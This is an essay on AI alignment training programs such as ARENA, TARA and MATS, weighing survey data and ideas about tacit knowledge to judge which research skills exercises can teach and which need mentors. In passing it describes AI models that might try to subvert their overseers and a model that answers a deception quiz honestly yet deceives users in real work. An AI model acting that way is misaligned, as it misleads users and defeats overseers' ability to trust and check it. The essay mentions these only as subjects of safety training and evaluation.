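# What alignment training programs show about which research skills can be taught from a curriculum

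## Alignment research skills and the two kinds of training program

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Researchers organize the work into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and standards of success. One agenda is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not have settled it alone. An agenda may depend on a handful of people, who may leave because they change employers, lose their funding or stop believing in the approach. Their papers and code stay online, but whether newcomers could resume the work depends on how much of their knowledge is in the papers and how anyone could learn the rest.

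Comparing two kinds of program for new alignment researchers gives some rough evidence about which research skills a curriculum can teach and which require a mentor. In an exercise-based course, such as ARENA in London, participants spend most of their time on written exercises with known solutions, working alone or in pairs with help from teaching assistants. A mentor-matched fellowship, such as MATS in Berkeley and London, assigns each participant to an experienced researcher for a research project.

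### A day at ARENA, a summer at MATS

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) ran its ninth round in October and November 2026. In its call for applicants, ARENA (2026) planned for around 30 participants and four to five weeks of teaching. An optional first week would cover the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks would cover interpretability and transformers (the architecture behind language models), reinforcement learning, and evaluating models, with one week for each. Participants would spend the final week on a small project.

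*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes a day that runs from 10am to 6pm, with a lecture at ten, lunch at noon, a break at half past three and about six hours of actual work. Participants work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code for them to complete. On one of the days they build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. Each exercise isolates a small concept and comes with a solution, according to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 guide by another participant. When one partner is stuck, the other often knows how to go on, and when both are stuck, they call a teaching assistant. The notebooks often hold more than a day's work, so people skip exercises or look at the answer, which ARENA recommends.

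The course becomes less structured in later weeks. After the core interpretability exercises, participants choose among further sets on topics such as circuit discovery. In the last week they pick a published paper and try to replicate its results, or extend them if time allows. This gives them a short period of something like research, mostly on questions that have already been answered. The 2025 guide also criticized the course for having almost no content on how to align AI systems, despite having "alignment" in its name. ARENA has since added a chapter on alignment science and material on AI control, meaning methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.

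A MATS fellowship has no syllabus of this kind. The summer 2026 cohort was the program's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks; the autumn cohort, which MATS (2026) scheduled to finish on December 4, had ten. According to MATS's guide for applicants (2026), the fellow and mentor usually settle the project's scope in the early weeks, the fellow writes a research plan, and the phase ends with a poster session for other people in the field. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. They also work with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project and helps when it stalls. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS estimates that roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the program falls in that extension.

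Streams, the groups that form around a mentor and an agenda, differ in who chooses the project. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One mentor in AI control proposes several projects and lets fellows pick one or pitch their own. In the largest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas in an opening session. Fellows get about a week to try some out and receive their assignments in the second week. A fellow can therefore go through the whole summer without having to find a problem from scratch, which is supposedly the skill mentors are best placed to teach.

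Mentors don't necessarily teach people to code experiments either. Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, says on the MATS page that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch, so he prefers applicants who already work fast. ARENA exists partly to teach that speed, and it lists MATS among the places its alumni go next.

### Four skills in one project

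"Research skill" covers several abilities that a person may have in very different amounts. An interpretability project shows them apart. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model internally registers that a statement it is reading is false. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, the activation vector *h*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this vector as input and computes

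*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The team collects statements labeled true or false, records *h* for each, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* matches the labels as closely as possible.

Getting a linear probe to work takes **implementation skill**, the ability to build, run and debug a specified experiment or to carry out a specified proof technique. The programmer has to read the activations from the right layer and position in the text, keep the test statements out of the training set, and suspect a bug when accuracy is 100%. ARENA's syllabus includes linear probes, which suit a curriculum because a notebook can include a working version for comparison.

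Now suppose that the probe labels 95% of unseen statements correctly. The team could try it on statements about a different subject, read through its errors, check whether it has only learned to detect the word "not", or add *w* to the model's activations and see whether the model's answers change. Any of these might take a week, and there is no solution file. Choosing well among them is a matter of **research taste**. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, defined the term broadly in 2025 as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This definition includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, telling a decisive experiment from an inconclusive one, and recognizing which claim in a set of messy results is worth communicating.

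Taste also includes **problem selection**, the decision about what to work on. For example, building probes for falsehood may not be worthwhile if reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers would catch more lies with less effort. Nanda's stream at MATS begins with the question of which problems stand between present methods and the ones people will need when AI reaches human-level generality, and which of those problems researchers can make progress on with today's models. Problem selection needs separate treatment because it can take months or years to learn whether a choice of problem was good.

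The last of the four is **conceptual judgment**, the ability to tell whether a framing, definition or argument captures the problem it is meant to capture. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A good probe shows only that someone can read the label off the activations, which is not enough to establish that the team has found the model's truth feature. The model may not use that direction, or it may be tracking something that merely correlates with truth in the team's data, such as what most people would say. There might also be no single thing inside the network that corresponds to the word "truth". A person could write flawless code, run all the sensible follow-ups and still miss that "feature" had changed meaning between the question and the answer.

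The boundary between conceptual judgment and taste is blurry, and Nanda counts conceptual frameworks among taste's ingredients. Still, some mentors select for conceptual judgment by itself. The agent foundations stream at MATS works on mathematical theories of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Its description gives an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, which implies that no amount of mathematical skill can make up for a complete lack of philosophical skill. According to the description, an applicant with deep mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

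### Written and unwritten knowledge

Notebooks, papers and code contain codified knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work but have not written down, or could not fully write down. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from skills such as cycling. A cyclist stays upright through many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, but cannot say what those acts are, and focusing on them spoils the performance. Polanyi thought that expert recognition works the same way. A medical student can read a list of symptoms in a textbook but can't use it until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. Instructions help, but pupils always have to work out for themselves how the words apply to the case at hand. The feeling that a probe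 with 95% accuracy looks suspicious may well be tacit knowledge.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years observing physicists, defined tacit knowledge more broadly than Polanyi, whose examples make it sound impossible to ever write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) applies the term to things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into words, formulas or diagrams. Much of this knowledge is unwritten for mundane reasons, such as scientists keeping a trick to themselves or a journal not having room for it. In a new and difficult experiment, so many things might matter that the writer doesn't realize readers need to hear about one of them, and readers don't know to ask. Some habits make an experiment work without anyone noticing, and visitors to the laboratory pick them up without noticing either. The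 extreme case for Collins is abilities like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how they do it.

Collins studied the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported exceptionally high values for about 20 years, and no Western laboratory could match them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow team came away convinced that the Russian results were real, but still failed to match them for months. They succeeded in June 1999, during a second visit. One of them then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributed only part of the delay to tacit knowledge, since Western physicists also suspected that the Russians had special crystals. He also thought that adding a little more information to experimental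 reports would make such results easier to reproduce.

That suggestion makes sense only for knowledge that people could write down but haven't. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later used this distinction to classify tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle, and matters little to work done at a keyboard. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language, and newcomers acquire it by living among the people who have it. For an alignment agenda, the relational part might be a list of failed probe designs, which the researchers could write up in an afternoon before they left. The collective part might be a shared sense of what counts as a convincing explanation of a network, and an exit memo would preserve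 little of it.

Writing a skill down is also different from teaching it. Polanyi gave a formula for staying on a bicycle, in which the rider corrects a tilt of angle α at speed *v* by steering along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α. No human rides by this formula, but a robot might, and Collins concluded from this that cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on his book, objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human rider knows how to ride. For training programs, the objection seems right. A mentor could publish excellent rules for choosing experiments, and they might help a reader's judgment no more than the formula helps a cyclist ride. The only way to find out is to see whether people who study the rules get better at choosing experiments.

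### The missing control groups

A clean test would randomly assign suitable applicants to a course, a fellowship or neither. Judges who did not know which group each applicant was in would then rate the applicants' later work on each of the four skills. Neither ARENA nor MATS has published anything like this.

The two kinds of program also admit different people. For its eighth round, in May and June 2026, ARENA (2026) received 571 applications, and 26 people finished the program. Its staff look mainly for people with technical aptitude, especially in Python, who are likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for about 120 offers in the summer cohort. On its largest track, language models scored applications on research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and the mentors' streams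 then ranked the applicants who passed. Each program takes roughly one applicant in twenty, so graduates of either would probably do better than average even if they had learned nothing there. Some people attend ARENA and then MATS, so both programs can count the same career as a success.

The two programs also measure their results differently. ARENA asks participants to rate their own competence out of ten before and after the course. MATS collects mentor ratings, tracks publications and runs an opt-in alumni survey, and the outcomes it displays on its website are careers and papers. A gain in confidence at building a transformer can't be compared on a common scale with a published paper. A mentor's rating of a fellow's work also doesn't show how good the fellow was on arrival.

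In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, its author argued that people who went from a two-week version of the course to elite fellowships would very likely have got in anyway, because all these programs select for much the same qualities. One of ARENA's organizers replied that ARENA had looked, in unpublished work, at applicants near the borderline of admission, and that attending seemed to affect what they did next. But the organizer conceded that signaling could explain this effect, because other programs and employers may take a place at ARENA as a mark of quality, whatever the person learned there.

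Even a perfect trial of ARENA would not isolate the effect of its written materials, because participants also have a partner, teaching assistants, guest speakers, and daily lunch in a building full of safety researchers. MATS also combines methods, running workshops and seminars alongside the mentoring. People who work through ARENA's notebooks at home come closest to learning from written materials alone, but the before-and-after surveys cover only the participants in London.

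## What participants in exercise-based courses report

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day of the course and again on the last day. In ARENA 8.0, its mid-2026 round, it surveyed all 26 people who finished. They rated their competence in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also rated their confidence at particular tasks, such as building a given type of program. Both surveys included these ratings, so ARENA could compare the averages. In the final survey, participants also estimated how long the material would have taken them to learn alone, and said what they had gained and what ARENA should change.

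### Four cohorts of self-ratings

In ARENA 8.0, participants' average rating for interpretability rose from 3.7 to about 6.4. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The biggest rise for a single task was for building a PPO agent, from 2.9 to 7.6. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves an agent's behavior in steps of limited size.

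ARENA had asked earlier cohorts most of the same questions. The table compares ARENA 8.0 with ARENA 5.0 (28 participants, spring 2025), ARENA 6.0 (27 participants, autumn 2025) and ARENA 7.0 (29 participants, January and February 2026). A circuit is a group of network components that together produce a particular behavior. A DQN (deep Q-network) agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action it can take.

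| Average self-rating, before → after | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Building a DQN agent | 4.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | – | – | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
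| Evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 4.2 → 9.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

Every average rating rose in every cohort, with gains of 2.4 to 3.6 points for whole subjects. The cohorts were quite different. Mid-career software engineers made up a large part of ARENA 7.0, while 12 of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 had doctorates or were working toward them. ARENA also made its largest curriculum expansion between those two rounds. Chance can't explain gains this regular, but it is a little suspicious that they varied so little when both the participants and the material changed. Perhaps anyone who spends a month studying these subjects with good peers reports a gain of about three points out of ten.

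Participants' mood may also affect how they rate themselves. Participants in ARENA 7.0 gave the course 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment, the highest score of the four cohorts, and also gave themselves the highest final ratings in all three subjects. ARENA took the high self-ratings as a sign of an unusually strong group, which is plausible because that cohort also started higher in reinforcement learning and evaluations. But people probably also rate themselves more generously when they fill in a form on the last day of a course they loved.

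In every cohort, participants' confidence at the interpretability and reinforcement learning tasks in the table rose more than their self-rating for the subject as a whole. One reason is that a 10 for building a DQN agent means being sure of building one, which a participant can reach in a few days, while a 10 for reinforcement learning means complete expertise in a research field. A week of lectures also makes a beginner more aware of how large that field is. In addition, the surveys ask about tasks that participants have just practiced. In ARENA 8.0, confidence at building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10. All 26 had spent a week on transformer exercises, each of which came with a solution.

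In both 2026 cohorts, participants' confidence in designing an evaluation rose by less than their rating for the subject, an exception to the pattern. Participants in ARENA 7.0 had little room to improve, since they started at 6.4. Those in ARENA 8.0 started at 5.0 and finished at 8.1, the lowest final figure of the four cohorts. Participants may find it harder to feel certain about a task when there is no exact description of a finished answer.

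### Confidence and performance

All of these figures measure confidence, and the surveys didn't test whether participants can do what they say they can. Participants may also have misjudged their starting skill. People who overrate themselves at first, because they don't yet know what there is to learn, will report too small a gain, and people who underrate themselves will report too large a one. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 thought their early ratings had been too high for this reason. ARENA then began asking participants on the last day how accurate their first self-assessment had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most said about right, two said they had overestimated themselves, and a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. The starting figures are therefore probably not far off on average, although the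 gains in ARENA 8.0 may be slightly inflated.

The larger problem is the reliance on self-report, which ARENA has known about for years. In their 2023 write-up of its second round, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed an alternative: evaluating each participant's final project for depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and good research code, partly to test independent research skill. ARENA's accounts of its four cohorts in 2025 and 2026 include no such scores. Applicants take a coding test to get in, but it consists of general programming puzzles, and ARENA doesn't report repeating it at the end. A short building task, set before and after the course and graded by someone who did not know which attempt was which, would be better evidence of implementation skill than all the ratings in the table.

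The surveys also don't measure research taste. They cover whether participants can identify a circuit, but not whether they would know which circuit was worth looking for. Asked an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained, ARENA 8.0 participants mentioned machine learning skills and knowledge 18 times, personal connections 12 times, confidence 5 times and career prospects 4 times. In the previous two cohorts, connections and confidence together came up about twice as often as skills. One ARENA 5.0 participant did report "a bit more research taste", but credited conversation rather than the exercises, saying how good it had been to talk about their opinions of different research paths.

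### Four weeks in London, or nine at home

Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material equally well on their own, compared with four weeks of teaching. Earlier cohorts estimated 9.3, 10.8 and 9.4 weeks. The ARENA 8.0 total consisted of 2.6 weeks for the basics of neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. By these estimates, the course saves the most time in reinforcement learning and almost none in evaluations. The interpretability estimate was down from 3.2 and 3.5 weeks in the two previous cohorts. The reinforcement learning estimate did not fall, so easier home study with better AI assistants seems unlikely to explain the drop.

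These are guesses, since almost none of the participants had tried studying the material alone, and they assume that a person doing so would finish. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said that the main benefit was that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. A participant in ARENA 5.0 who had tried studying alone felt their momentum fading after the first week at home.

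Most participants say that learning the material alone would have taken a bit more than twice as long. This suggests that the exercises don't depend heavily on tacit knowledge. If they did, participants would presumably say that they could not have learned the material alone at any speed. At home they mainly lacked a timetable, company and someone to ask, none of which is unwritten knowledge about implementation.

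Collins's visitors to laboratories picked up habits without noticing, so course participants may be unaware of some of what they learned from other people. But many participants in ARENA 8.0 called pair programming the most valuable format for the curriculum and credited it with passing on skills the curriculum did not cover, although opinions of it varied more than opinions of anything else in the program. One ARENA 5.0 participant said the transfer of skills between partners was probably the most valuable thing they had gained. Someone watching a partner debug can see which error the partner suspects first, which a notebook with a clean solution doesn't show.

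### The evaluations week

At the end of ARENA 8.0, participants rated themselves higher in evaluations than in the other two main subjects, yet only one participant in 26 chose the evaluations week as their favorite part of the curriculum. Participants often found its exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks. They said the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some also wanted more explicit guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

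There is good evidence that the evaluations week needed more editing, which may explain what participants reported better than the idea that exercises can teach people to build things but not to develop judgment. The week is the newest of the main chapters, added by ARENA in autumn 2024. Feedback from ARENA 5.0 identified two of its days for improvement. For ARENA 6.0, staff rebuilt the exercises on AI agents around Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute, and for ARENA 8.0 they added material on AI control. Each cohort therefore got some exercises that few people had tried before.

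A chapter can go from mediocre to well liked without anyone having found a way to teach judgment. When ARENA participants rated how well structured the material was in 2023, the median was 9 out of 10 for the interpretability chapter, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for a chapter on training large models. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed much of the drop to the later chapters having had less user testing. ARENA planned to fold the most important parts of the material on large models into other chapters. Reinforcement learning is now one of the most popular weeks, with 8 of the 26 votes for favorite in ARENA 8.0.

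Polish doesn't explain the complaint about feedback quite as well. In the reinforcement learning week, a participant building a DQN agent writes code that trains a network to output a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. The code pushes this value toward

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A participant who gets the formula wrong will usually find out within minutes, because the agent fails to learn a simple game.

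An evaluation can run perfectly and be worthless. Suppose that a participant writes 100 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would deceive a user, and the model picks the deceptive answer 12 times. The uncertainty in that rate is roughly

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.03,

or three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The participant also needs a baseline, such as how often the model picks the corresponding answer when nothing is at stake, since it may just be careless. A notebook could teach both of these points in an afternoon, and ARENA's participants were right to ask for them. But the model might answer a quiz about deception honestly and still deceive people in real work, or the reverse. Whether the quiz measures the thing that its author is worried about is a matter of conceptual judgment, and no error message will appear if it does not.

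This difficulty would naturally show up first in the evaluations week. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes starting with something concrete, such as a well-known paper on how GPT-2 works out which name should complete a sentence, then replicating and understanding it, and finally turning the replication into exercises. Participants who work through exercises like these get both the question and the standard of success from the original paper. In the evaluations week they have to think about how a model might cause harm, decide what to test for and generate the questions themselves, so they need to know what a good answer would look like.

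On balance, the lack of polish explains most of the complaints, so they are only weak evidence of a limit to what exercises can teach. A better-edited week with worked examples of good and bad evaluations would show how much of the problem remains. If participants still could not tell whether their own evaluations were any good, the explanation based on judgment would be much more plausible.

### Courses taught by other people

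ARENA publishes its notebooks, and several groups have built their own courses on them. These courses give a better indication than the London surveys of how well the written materials work without the people who wrote them.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, is a 14-week part-time program that uses the ARENA curriculum with permission. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in their own city on Saturdays from 9:30am to 5pm, heard a one-hour lecture and worked in pairs through about one day of ARENA material, with help from a single remote teaching assistant. They studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week outside these sessions. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at this pace, so the organizers left out reinforcement learning. They kept the last three weeks for projects.

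TARA was much less selective than ARENA. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants based on written applications, without interviews, and 19 of the 21 finished. Each participant put down a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back for attending at least ten sessions and completing a project, which may have helped them finish. The finishers rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.43 out of 10 on average. Each week, the organizers asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the key ideas to a newcomer, and the answers were mostly between moderately and very confident. Confidence was lowest in the week on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello that interpretability researchers use as a test case.

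The program cost 899 Australian dollars per participant. This figure somewhat understates the full cost because, as TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* explains, the organizers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and the venues were free. Still, adding one more participant cost only about 382 dollars, up to the point where TARA would have needed a second teaching assistant.

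TARA also asked the finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and 9 of the 19 put their chances at 30% or lower. These estimates aren't directly comparable with TARA's own completion rate of 90%, since TARA covered only part of the curriculum and the people answering had just finished a course they liked. But they are consistent with what the participants in London said about structure. Meeting in person with others one day a week and paying a small deposit seem to provide much of that structure.

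The Finnish Center for Safe AI's *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a six-week course that two organizers set up for 12 people in summer 2025, with five weeks of remote study and one week of projects in Helsinki. The course involved much less contact than TARA. Its only teacher was a doctoral student who had attended ARENA and was available online for three or four hours a day, and the participants' time zones were up to 16 hours apart. The organizers encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but participants paired up only a few times and mostly worked through the notebooks alone, with significant help from language models. Every measure of self-assessed skill still rose, and the course met its targets of losing no more than a third of its participants and scoring 8 out of 10 for satisfaction.

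These participants were chosen from about 80 applicants through an interview and a coding test, and the organizers described them as very independent. Even so, several were highly stressed and needed reassurance from the teacher or a lighter workload, and some got lost in the material. The teacher wrote study tips that explained, at a high level, why participants were studying each part and which common mistakes to avoid. This is a small example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because someone who had been through the course knew things that were not in the notebooks and could write them down once other people needed them.

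The Finnish organizers thought that closed-ended exercises suited remote study but wanted people in the same place for open-ended projects. They also changed ARENA's threat modeling exercise, in which participants start with a property of a model and have 40 to 60 minutes to come up with a story about how it could cause harm. In the Finnish version, participants spent about two hours writing stories in which AI causes a disaster, commenting on each other's stories and revising their own. They then worked out which properties of a model someone could have measured to make the disaster less likely. Participants can't use a solution file to check whether their story is plausible, but other people can at least point out where it failed to convince them. Participants liked the workshop, though some wanted more discussion.

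ARBOx, a course in Oxford, compresses the ARENA syllabus into two weeks. Participants build a small GPT-2, learn interpretability techniques and replicate a paper or two, according to *Apply to ARBOx2* from the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI scheduled a fourth round for June and July 2026 (*Apply for ARBOx4*, 2026). James Lester, who worked on admissions and evaluation for two earlier rounds, reported that participants' agreement that the course had helped them develop technical skills averaged 9.15 out of 10. But Lester thought that a large part of the course's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which would be hard to get by studying the curriculum alone. Those benefits may not grow in proportion to a course's length, which would explain why a two-week version does so well. Lester also warned that self-reports at the end of a program can mislead,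 and was running a follow-up after six months.

These copies are good evidence that people who did not write ARENA's exercises can teach from them. The Finnish teacher had learned the material at ARENA, and Broeren, in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, asked applicants for a 2026 teaching job at TARA to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum. People who learn from the curriculum can therefore go on to teach it. It also doesn't need many teachers. An earlier TARA call for teaching assistants assigned each one about 26 participants in two cities, with all instruction and support online. TARA has grown quickly with this arrangement. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported that it had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026, and Broeren listed twelve cities, from Auckland to Delhi, as targets for the second.

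It is much less clear whether people learn as much from a copy as they do in London. TARA published no before-and-after ratings of skill, so its results can't be compared directly with ARENA's. According to Broeren, 9 of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA had tracked found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year, but there is no comparison group, and graduates with good news may be more likely to answer such surveys. TARA's organizers also suggested that giving participants ready-made project proposals might improve the final projects. The exercise-based course had apparently not left everyone able to come up with a good project, as one would expect if problem selection has to be learned some other way.

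### With no teacher at all

There is least evidence about people who study the notebooks at home. ARENA tells them that it doesn't expect them to keep up with the in-person cohort. In 2023 more than 300 people had joined an online group for studying the material, and the site had had over 2,800 visitors, according to O'Rourke and McDougall. Nobody seems to have published how many people studying at home finish, or how well they can do the exercises afterwards. Those who finish alone are probably unusually determined, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how everyone else would do.

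There is one small piece of evidence that the ARENA notebooks are useful outside ARENA's own classroom. In 2023 Neel Nanda's group at MATS used them extensively during its training phase, and 6 of the 15 participants ranked them among their three most helpful resources. However, these participants had passed a demanding selection process and had a leading interpretability researcher to learn from.

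After both of its later 2025 rounds, ARENA said that supporting outside courses and home learners would be a better use of its limited resources than making small improvements to its in-person program in London. It planned to publish recorded lectures, walkthroughs of key exercises and guidebooks for outside teaching assistants. In early 2026 it launched a new website for the material, with plans to add user accounts and progress trackers. These plans would let people use more of the teaching without ARENA's staff. Progress trackers might help a little with motivation, but they seem a poor substitute for a partner who expects you at a set time.

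### Materials that go out of date

A curriculum also needs people to keep it current. ARENA has warned after each of its last four rounds that the leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, and that it has to review its materials regularly. After ARENA 7.0, its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote the chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises on subjects such as interpreting models that reason in text before they answer. Staff also added new techniques for examining a model's internals and for training it on tasks with checkable answers. Participants in the next round asked for additional material, most often on red teaming, AI control in more depth, ways of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and how to work with AI coding agents. One asked whether interpretability should take up less of the course, given how priorities in the field had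 shifted.

Some material lasts longer, and participants who built transformers, DQN agents and PPO agents in 2023 would have found the same exercises in 2026. The changes have mostly been to the material around this core, which follows current research. The judgment about which techniques and problems deserve a newcomer's time therefore goes out of date fastest. That judgment comes from problem selection, and a set of exercises preserves the result without the reasoning behind it. Someone has to keep revisiting the choice, and ARENA hoped to hire a full-time developer in 2026 to keep the content up to date. Its old web pages will stay online so that existing links keep working, but ARENA no longer updates them. A newcomer who finds those pages first can still learn to build a transformer, but will get a picture of the field as of early 2026.

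## Ratings, careers and publications after fellowships

ARENA doesn't ask participants to rate their research taste, but MATS asked about it in two of its early cohorts. The more informative survey is from winter 2023–24, when 63 fellows worked with about 20 mentors for ten weeks. At the start and end, fellows rated themselves from 1 to 10 on technical depth, breadth of knowledge, research taste, and theory of change (an account of how a piece of research would improve the outcome of AI). Mentors rated them on the same four dimensions halfway through.

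| Dimension | What fellows rated | Fellows' average gain | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Technical skills for their own research direction | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth | Understanding of the major alignment organizations' agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | Ability to adjust a research direction independently | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Understanding of AI risk and ability to plan around it | +1.25 | 7.0 |

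### Fellows' ratings of their own taste

By these figures, fellows thought they had gained nearly as much in taste as in technical skill. On the taste scale, a 5 meant a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant they could typically find and pursue fruitful directions on their own, and a 10 meant they could lead a research team. The average gain of 1.35 points is almost half the distance from 5 to 8, which would be impressive for ten weeks.

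It is hard to rate one's own taste, though. A fellow who can't think of the better experiment won't know that they missed it, and ten weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether a research direction was any good. Some fellows gave themselves lower scores at the end than at the start. MATS suggested that they had realized how little they knew at first, or had just used the scale inconsistently, since they couldn't see their earlier answers. The gap between depth and taste is also too small to mean much. If individual gains had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is a guess, the average of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey would be uncertain by

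1.5 / √56 ≈ 0.2,

or about the size of the gap.

In summer 2023, MATS asked fellows about their improvement only at the end. Their ratings averaged 7.2 out of 10 for technical skill, 6.9 for iterating independently on a research direction and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. The order was the same the following winter, so it probably wasn't a fluke of one cohort. But these figures describe the program as it was almost three years ago, and MATS has since roughly doubled in size and changed how it selects fellows. It doesn't seem to have published self-ratings of taste for any later cohort.

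The MATS gains also can't be compared with ARENA's gains of about three points per subject, because the scales differ. ARENA's scale starts at complete beginner, and most participants are rating subjects that are fairly new to them. On MATS's scale for technical depth, a 5 is an average researcher in the field and a 10 is world class, and fellows rate themselves in the research direction a mentor has just selected them for. An ARENA participant might go from 3 to 6 in a week by learning the basics of reinforcement learning, while a MATS fellow would have to surpass a good part of the profession to go from 6 to 7.5.

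A mentor's taste can also improve a fellow's project without improving the fellow's taste. One fellow in summer 2023 thought they would have worked on "far less promising stuff" without their mentor's judgment. That is good evidence of the mentor's taste, but it doesn't show whether the fellow could choose as well alone the next time. In winter 2023–24 the most common arrangement was for mentors to shape the choice of project, and some assigned topics or offered a list. Other fellows may have helped too. One fellow thought constant conversation with peers had sped up their iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3", because peers could quickly tell them that an approach would fail or that somebody had already written about it.

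MATS seems to have taught parts of theory of change without relying on mentors. Among the summer 2023 fellows, those who attributed less of the program's value to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at it, and MATS took this as a sign that its coaching and other activities had helped. The following winter, MATS required fellows to write a research plan modeled on the Long-Term Future Fund's grant application, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how it makes decisions. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for money to extend their projects, 30 succeeded. It is unclear how much the training contributed, because there is no figure for similar applicants without it.

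Grant writing should be teachable through written guidance, because applicants fill in a form and know the reader's criteria. But a fellow can learn to justify a project well without getting better at choosing projects.

### What a mentor's rating measures

About five weeks into the program, mentors rated fellows' technical depth at 7.4 on average, on a scale where 5 was an average researcher in the field. They tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves. There are signs that mentors didn't pay close attention to the scale, though the fellows may have been that good. In summer 2023, a 7 for taste meant being able to find and pursue fruitful directions independently. MATS moved this description up to 8 for the winter, which should have raised the ratings of equally good fellows. The average taste rating only rose from 7.1 to 7.2, so mentors hardly reacted to the change, assuming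 they saw the same descriptions as fellows did.

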